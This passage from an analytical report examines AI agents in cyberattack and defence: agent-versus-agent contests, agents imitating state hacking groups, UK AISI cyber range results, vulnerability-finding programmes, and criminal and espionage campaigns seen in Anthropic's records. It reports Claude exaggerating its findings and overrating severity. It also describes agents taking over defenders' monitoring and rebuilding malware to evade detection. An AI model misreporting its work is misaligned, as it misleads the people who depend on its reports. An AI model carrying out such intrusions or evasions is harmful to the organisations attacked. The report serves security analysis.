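By the strictest standard, attackers succeeded 13 times (28.3%) and defenders 7 times (15.2%). With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The data are consistent with anything from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defenders to one of about 30 points for attackers, so they don't show that the two sides were equal. If the true rates were the same as those observed, a study would need around 150 attempts on each side, by the standard sample-size formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

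Defenders in the contest also had to meet a higher standard than attackers. Nobody broke into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven count as fully defended, because the strictest definition of a successful defence also requires a fix and uninterrupted service. Initial access is only the first step of an attack. Six attacking agents went on to capture the first of two target files, and one took full control of the opponent's machine. An equally strict standard for attackers would have put the defenders ahead again.

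The researchers, some of whom work for the company that develops the agent framework, argue that the result challenges claims that attackers have an advantage. It does show that attackers don't automatically have one when both sides have the same model, the same machine and the same few minutes. But those conditions exclude much of what the claims are about. The defending agents had full control of their machines and could install a fix immediately, without consulting other departments. The short matches probably hurt the attackers more, since they had to get through several stages. People also had to redirect the agents at times, so the contest wasn't purely a test of autonomy.

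### Agents that imitate state hackers

Much the same team later ran longer contests on larger networks. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed an attacking agent to behave like one of five state-linked groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean). APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's name for such groups. The instructions drew on the groups' published profiles in MITRE ATT&CK. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The AI defender ran on either the same model or a much smaller one, and had 30 minutes to prepare. Each pairing of group and defender competed once on a simulated company network and once on a military-style network that joined two organisations, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

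All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, giving the attackers full control of two to 12 machines. All ten on the military network failed or ended in stalemate, although one attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. Neither the choice of group nor the defender's model affected who won. On the company network, however, the smaller model lost about ten machines per run, while Opus 4.6 lost fewer than five.

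Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the two networks to their layout. The military network kept its parts strictly separate, so an attacker at the edge could not move further in. The six-hour limit may also partly explain the difference, because in their earlier work an unopposed agent needed about 48 hours to take over the military network and four to take over the company one. They say, however, that the attackers were repeating themselves well before the six hours were up.

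Quick detection did not help the defenders much. The defender that noticed its attacker soonest, after eight minutes, lost 12 machines, the most in any run. Changing the preset passwords on security software before the attack began helped more. Some defenders harmed themselves, for instance by locking themselves out or leaving a readable password behind while securing a machine.

Attribution means establishing who is behind an attack, and investigators often do it by comparing the attack's methods with the known habits of particular groups. On the study's company network, 55% to 80% of an agent's methods appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals could now pass for state groups, and that one country could easily make its attack look like another's. Governments rely on attribution when they impose sanctions or charge foreign officers,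 so a convincing disguise could do serious damage.

The evidence that agents can convincingly disguise themselves as real groups is weaker than the evidence that agents resemble each other. A match of 55–80% is hard to interpret without the score of an agent that had no group to imitate, because the profiles are long and include methods that many attackers use. All 20 runs opened with the same few methods. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents then took over the defender's monitoring software, which none of the profiles had told them to do. Habits typical of a particular group appeared only late in successful attacks. Several of the real groups write their own malicious software or disguise their communications, and an experienced investigator would look for this, but none of the agents did either.

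If attackers rely on similar agents, the early signs of an intrusion will reveal little about who ordered it. Investigators would then have to give more weight to other evidence, like the Russian comments in exploit_agent's code, though an impostor could plant those too. The finding comes almost entirely from one attacking model in one framework. A preliminary check in a second framework gave similar matches for two of the five groups.

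### Simulated company networks

Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 are no longer among the strongest models. For newer models, the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. AISI builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. Its first range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

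In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, six more than the next-best model. Human professionals need about 20 hours to finish, according to the same article. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. A later version of Mythos Preview had completed it by May.

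| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
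| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also tracks shorter tasks. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months; by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. There were only six tasks of the longest kind, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure how far above the trend they were.

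AISI's first two networks had no defences and contained deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the newest network, which is much harder, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The models were told only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

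Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, but GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is only about a third of the newer model's median. The long runs also affect how to interpret the imitation study's results on the military network, since a six-hour limit would have cut off GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy too.

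The models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, devised experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. It partly answers the objection that agents succeed only where somebody has left a known weakness for them to find.

However, the network was easier to attack than its designers had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, though real networks contain such mistakes too. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security fixes. At most organisations the network would be larger and messier, with real users and much of it in the cloud.

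Another company, Irregular, had tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on single tasks in simulated network attacks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94%. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every run on Zero Energy, so a high score on single tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can complete a long attack. Although GPT-6 Astra appears far better than its predecessor at breaking in, the two models did about equally well at avoiding detection, with 52% and 51%.

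AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so ordinary customers have access to less capability than these results suggest. Open-weight models were six to ten months behind in AISI's tests from 2025. The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that the best models can carry out a long intrusion alone, but only weak evidence that criminals can do the same today. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

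### What the tests leave out

Very few of these tests included an active defender. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or defending agent to respond to alarms. The two studies with active defenders used older models, so they don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would have performed against an equally strong opponent. In the earlier work by Balassone and colleagues, adding a defending agent lowered attackers' success by between zero and 55%. AISI is adding active defences to its networks.

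A test agent faces no penalty for being caught. One attacker on the military network tried more than 80,000 passwords and risked only failed guesses. For the break-even example, Zero Energy provides a cost of $168 per attempt and a success rate close to 100%, but no value for the chance of detection or the loss it would bring. A careful attacker would need those two missing values to decide whether to use an agent at all.

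Researchers also give the agent its target. Criminals have to find organisations that are both weak and worth robbing, and may spend a lot on networks that turn out to be neither, but they can give up and move on. The profit-seeking attacker that Zhuo and colleagues have in mind could do very well with a model that completes The Last Ones three times in ten. The useful figure would be the share of ordinary organisations that an agent can break into at a given cost, which tests on a single simulated network cannot measure, however realistic the network is.

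Some limits of the tests make the agents look weaker than they are. AISI used a simple framework and a tight computing limit for its shorter tasks to keep the results comparable over time. It allowed 40 times as much computing on its networks and found that performance would probably still have improved with more. Zorz notes that a better framework, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could also have improved the results on Zero Energy. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

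The tests ended when the agent had reported a flaw, captured a file or gained control of a machine, and none required it to make money. A criminal still has to work out which of the victim's files matter, set a price, persuade the victim to pay and collect the money without being traced. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to take over part of this work by searching documents, images and recordings for whatever is most valuable in each system. That would make it worthwhile to tailor attacks even to small victims. Until now, criminals have used the same ransom scheme on everyone because tailoring cost too much.

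## What legitimate developers' agents have achieved on real systems

Outside the laboratory, legitimate developers have used agents mainly to find flaws in software that other people depend on. These agents stop after reporting, demonstrating or repairing a flaw, whereas a criminal's agent would go on to use it to break in. The table describes five features of the best-known cases that also matter when judging attackers.

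| Case | Result | How people checked it | Human work | Cost | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW on HackerOne, 2025 | About 1,060 reports in 90 days | Automatic tests, then review by people | Choosing targets, reviewing reports | Not disclosed | XBOW ran the agent itself |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | 54 of 63 planted flaws, 18 real ones | Automatic tests; engineers reproduced the real flaws | Up to two years of building, none during the final | $359,000 for seven teams | Commercial models |
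| Google's Big Sleep, 2025 | 20 flaws in its first public batch | The agent reproduced each flaw, then an expert reviewed it | Expert review | Not disclosed | Google |
| Claude models, mainly Mythos Preview, on open-source software, 2026 | 37,966 possible flaws | Outside firms reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 | Six security firms, plus the software's maintainers | Under $20,000 for one large search; total not disclosed | Anthropic and selected partners |
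| Mythos Preview on HAWK, 2026 | A much faster attack on a signature scheme | Working attack code, outside academics | One researcher for about a week | About $100,000 | Anthropic and selected partners |

### Searching for bounties

XBOW's agent looks for flaws in websites and web applications. It climbed HackerOne's US leaderboard through bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Of its roughly 1,060 reports, 54 were rated critical and 242 high, according to the newsletter The Donut (2025). NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports only 285 vulnerabilities, probably by a narrower count.

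XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person gives the agent a web address and perhaps some login details, and it then works alone. Ordinary software tests whether each flaw is real. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the New York University professor who presented the work, warned against relying on a language model for that check. People then validate the findings, as HackerOne requires for AI-generated reports.

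The leaderboard that XBOW topped adds up points across many targets, which favours an agent that can work on many of them at once. First place therefore doesn't show that XBOW is a better hacker than the best people. Because it works this way, XBOW is the closest lawful counterpart to high-volume crime, except that the companies had invited it. About 45% of its reports were still awaiting resolution when XBOW published its account.

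Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, searches source code for flaws. In August 2025 Google announced that the agent had found and reproduced 20 flaws in widely used open-source software without help. A human expert reviewed each report before Google sent it.

### A contest in finding and repairing flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that could find and repair software flaws. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human intervention. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by researchers including some of its competitors and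 organisers.

Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the cost at about $152 per task, where a task is any successful submission, such as a demonstration of a flaw, a patch or an assessment of a warning. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, that the teams found. The $5,000 figure includes the expense of several teams finding the same flaw, but neither it nor the $152 figure includes the cost of building the systems.

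Reliability had a large effect on the scores. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through, and the winner, Team Atlanta, built up most of its lead after that. Many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with a fuzzer, a conventional tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly thanks to language models.

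Zhang and colleagues then gave two simple agents a demonstration of each flaw and asked for patches. Human inspection found that 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were wrong despite passing every automatic check, as were 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others introduced new bugs. Running the models for both agents cost about $340, while inspecting the patches took two person-weeks. The finalists' own patches ranged from 23% to 100% correct. These results quantify the earlier argument that repairs are harder to check than attacks.

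The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18, and security engineers later reproduced 27 candidate issues before contacting the software's maintainers. Woeste explains in *Hack to the Future* that some of the 27 did not count as security problems under a project's own rules, and that maintainers had already fixed others. One team's system, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of those flaws and fixed 36. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, so attackers can download them too.

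### What Mythos Preview found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an outsider crash the machine. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. That total is a fairer measure of the cost than the less than $50 spent on the successful run, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

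Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. In a test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, the model wrote 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its figures. The Firefox test doesn't settle the first point, because it measured how well the model exploited known flaws. Mozilla's results are more relevant. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two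 releases earlier with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may also have searched harder with Mythos Preview.

About 50 partners used the model on their own software in the project's first weeks. Together with Anthropic, they found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't verify the partners' totals, but they can follow what happened to flaws in open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running count.

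| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic (2026) sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the possible flaws they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total, and the confirmed flaws include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws.

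VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to counting methods. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which it knows of a released fix. That broader count was 421 in September, so maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in roughly two months. In the same period Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more candidates, far more than maintainers fixed by either count.

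Claude tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with 89% of its ratings in a sample of 198. But by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, and they agreed that only 62% belonged in either category. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and maintainers put 51.3% there. Both later comparisons suggest that about two-fifths of the flaws Claude rates as serious are less serious than that.

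### A maintainer's view

In May 2026 Mythos Preview reported five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program found on a vast number of devices. After hours of checking, curl's maintainers were left with one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the process in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

That single find prompted a community search that found 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. All were of medium or low severity. This is relevant to Lohn's argument that a weaker attacker may find what a stronger defender has missed. One pass by a leading model clearly missed some flaws in curl, although nobody controlled for how much effort went into each search.

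Other evidence suggests more overlap between the flaws Claude finds and those other people find. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger and argues that other people find the flaws while reports are waiting to be sent. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude found twice, so the count is only an upper limit on how often other people found the same flaws.

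In October 2026 Anthropic opened a scanning service to open-source projects that sign up for it. curl joined, and Stenberg reports that 41 of the service's 45 findings identified actual problems. Of 34 published reports, the maintainers had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. These figures can both be right because a real bug is often not a security flaw. Users had never run into many of the bugs, and Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial.

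### The attack on HAWK

A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method may force people to abandon it, whereas a programming error can usually be patched. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is authentic, designed to resist future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) lists Leiden researchers among HAWK's designers. HAWK was not yet in use, but the US standards institute NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

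Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could use it in an attack, but they had not settled whether one could be found efficiently.

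For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack would take an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers had promised, and HAWK would lose much of its appeal.

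Several copies of the model worked together in a closed environment with mathematical software and published research. They surveyed the literature, tried out ideas and ran experiments. One copy rejected the decisive idea as unworkable, but another kept going and found how to use it. The two then exchanged messages and agreed that the attack worked. Finding, developing and verifying it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model use. The only researcher involved had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work.

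The result was easy to check, because a program can run the attack and test whether it recovers the key. Anthropic also consulted academics, and told HAWK's designers in June. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

A companion result shows how much the ease of checking matters. Mythos Preview also sped up the best attack of its type on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The model took about a week to find the improvement, again for roughly $100,000, and needed several messages urging it not to give up or switch to an easier target. The attack remains far too expensive to carry out, so it could not be checked by running it, and two researchers spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was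 correct. Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality.

The HAWK result is strong evidence that an agent can do original research with little expert guidance, but weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Experts have broken other candidate schemes late in NIST's reviews without this kind of help, including SIKE, which took an hour to break on a laptop. Anthropic's model made only limited progress against several better-established methods. A spy service that found a similar weakness in a scheme already in use would have strong reasons to keep it secret. It could easily afford $100,000, but in July 2026 it could not simply have rented the model.

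### What legitimacy gives and what it costs

Owners have their own source code and can let an agent experiment freely on a copy of the software. Carlini and colleagues also had a tool that reliably recognised one common class of flaw, so the model could discard its mistakes before anyone saw them. Criminals can use the same method on open-source software, but not on a stranger's network.

A legitimate developer can also ask the maintainers, who know whether outsiders can reach the faulty code and whether the problem matters. The laboratories also fund this work. They donated the language-model credits for DARPA's final, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

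For every flaw its agent finds, a legitimate developer must have someone reproduce it, judge its severity, check for an existing fix and write a report. By convention, the maintainers then have about 90 days before the details become public. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Checking findings more carefully and reporting fewer of them seems to help get flaws fixed. KIberblick's own AI-assisted search produced 120 findings in 15 projects, each checked before reporting, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison with Anthropic's 12% is rough, because KIberblick's smaller project did not have thousands of recent reports waiting for an answer. Companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast largely because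 they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But exploitation would also be low if the fixes arrived before attackers found the flaws.

Anthropic's figure of 629 counts the fixes that maintainers have published, not how many people have installed them. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but not yet patched everywhere. Releasing patches faster therefore gives a system like exploit_agent more flaws to exploit, unless people also install the patches faster.

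## Campaigns seen by AI companies in their own records

Attackers, unlike legitimate developers, do not publish what their agents achieve, but those who use a model hosted by an AI company leave a detailed record with that company. The record can include every instruction the attacker typed, every action the agent took, the results its tools returned and the time of each step. The company can usually look up whether a person or an agent carried out a particular step, while someone who investigates the victim's network afterwards often has to guess.

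However, a provider's records cover only what passes through its own service. They leave out anything attackers do by hand, with ordinary software, with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on their own machines. Providers also report only the misuse they notice and choose to publish. For *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The company's count of 832 banned accounts is a better guide to everyday misuse.

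Even a complete transcript can be misleading, because it includes the model's own account of how well it did. If an agent wrongly reports that it has stolen a working password, that report looks the same in the log as a true one. The provider has to check such claims against later steps in the attack or with the victim.

In August 2025, Anthropic published an extortion case in which the attacker used Claude. Anthropic's later *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attacker started from compromised VPNs, the connections that staff use to reach a company's network from outside, and that people directed the operation throughout. Anthropic calls this style of attack "vibe hacking". The operator gives the model a general aim, such as finding out what a stolen password opens, and leaves it to write the scripts and keep trying. Adkins and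 colleagues described more automation in the same case, with the attacker using Claude to automate the whole process.

### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which people did much less of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for actors that misuse AI.) The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

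The group had built a framework around Claude Code. A coordinating program tracked each attack and gave small tasks to several copies of Claude, which scanned systems, tested passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted stolen data. Almost all the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones, and the group's own code mainly connected them to the model. Claude kept notes on what it found, so the operators could stop an attack and resume it days later, or pass it on to colleagues. Anthropic saw signs that other teams took over the access for longer-term work after the agents had got in and collected what the group wanted.

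People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final selection of data to take and keep. technology24foryou's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

| Part of the attack | Claude working alone | Person reviewing and approving |
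|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

People accounted for 3–5% of the time in these examples, if the short reviews went with the short runs and the long reviews with the long ones. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the effort across the whole campaign. That share is presumably higher because people also spent time choosing targets and setting up attacks.

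The AI's 80–90% share is of tactical work, meaning the individual steps of an attack. Anthropic estimated it from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. The figure is weak evidence of who supplied the judgement, because an operator can approve an attack on a government agency in a minute, and that decision may matter more than a thousand scans. The true share could be lower, because the total leaves out any hacking the operators did by hand, outside Claude. Anthropic does not say whether it counted the work of building the framework.

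Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its findings carefully, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of this checking is easy to automate, since a program can try a password. But recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes someone who knows the subject. Spies want information more than access, so they probably have more of this kind of checking to do than thieves.

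### The critics of Anthropic's account

Anthropic's findings, published on 13 November 2025, met with immediate scepticism. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other organisations check whether the same attackers had been in their systems. A consultant who writes as Kostas T made the same complaint and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" in a comment quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

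The missing traces are the most serious problem, because without them nobody outside Anthropic, the victims and the authorities could confirm the break-ins, let alone how much of the work the AI had done. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, describes the group as likely linked to China, but its details appear to come from Anthropic's report and so add no independent confirmation.

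Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, objected for a different reason. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refuses to believe that attackers can make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can" and asks why they should get what they want 90% of the time when other users do not. But Anthropic's percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, not how often it complied or succeeded, and the attackers apparently failed to breach most of the 30 targets. Researchers at New York University had also built a comparable framework earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, CyberScoop reported.

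*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that several experts doubted agents could complete an attack without human help. In their experience, agents could not yet finish tasks with many steps alone, and did not automate attacks much better than tools that had existed for decades. AISI's tests have since shown that the best models from 2026 can carry out a long intrusion alone, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from the same autumn as the campaign, was reliable only on short tasks.

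GTG-1002's framework suited a model with that limitation because it divided attacks into small tasks and brought in a person before the riskiest steps. Anthropic's account is plausible as a description of many short jobs under light supervision. It would be much less plausible if Anthropic had claimed that Claude ran whole intrusions alone.

Beaumont also said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Anthropic agrees that the tools were not new, and expects imitators partly because the attackers relied on common software. It considers the campaign new because people had to do so little. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives. He told Chris Murphy, a US senator alarmed by the report, that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Anthropic does have a commercial interest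 in how people see its models, as does a competitor such as Meta, which is a good reason to want outside evidence but not a reason to conclude that the account is true or false.

Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected its public summary, which had said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The attack made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, which is still faster than a person can work. Anthropic did not publish traces of the campaign, which left a larger gap in the evidence, but its September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for several cases.

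### A Russian-linked group that rebuilt its tools

That report describes an espionage group, GTG-20006, whose members include a Russian speaker. Anthropic finds the evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

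Agents worked at every stage. They researched targets, set up websites, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Inside a victim's systems, they ran commands, collected passwords and moved between machines under the operators' direction. They extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

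The group had also automated its response to detection. Agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, then put it back into use. Previously, a group had to pay its programmers to replace detected malware, which gave defenders some time.

This weakens Lohn's argument that failed attacks help defenders by revealing the attacker's tools. In the break-even formula, it reduces d, the loss from being detected, so attackers can be detected more often and still break even. Anthropic goes further, saying that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get round detections faster than defenders write them. That applies mainly to products that recognise known files. A rebuilt program must still do something suspicious when it runs. Rebuilding it does not hide the group's servers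 or the accounts it has taken over, or reduce the harm the group would suffer from an arrest or a diplomatic scandal.

The group took the complete mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the full set of development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design, parts and suppliers. It broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach travellers connected with Ukraine. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government technology authority.

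The operators chose the targets and directed the agents inside victims' networks. For the email operations, they mainly revised the agents' written instructions. A team without AI would have needed programmers to keep replacing detected tools, people to run the email campaigns, and engineers and analysts to make sense of what the team stole. A state intelligence service presumably has such people already, so the agents probably let the group work faster and with fewer people rather than giving it new abilities. Anthropic does not say how many people took part, so the saving in staff is impossible to estimate.

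Outside evidence supports this case better than it does GTG-1002. Microsoft published its own findings on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Those findings support the claim that the attacks took place, but the account of how people and agents divided the work still comes from Anthropic's records.

### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic banned several operators it suspects are affiliates, and tracks them together as GTG-50014. Each operator had their own tools, but they used similar methods.

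Most of the attackers' break-ins began with a stolen or carelessly exposed password or access key. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left in the code. The keys found this way, together with stolen keys to software developers' accounts, gave the operator access in most of the confirmed breaches. The search used a conventional scanner, so much of the scale at this stage came from ordinary automation, which criminals had long before language models.

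The agents helped more once an operator had a working key. As in the extortion case of August 2025, the operator set a general aim. The agent then examined the unfamiliar system, wrote and ran scripts, summarised what it found and repeated the process until it had finished. Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. In one attack, they went from one key stolen from a developer to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

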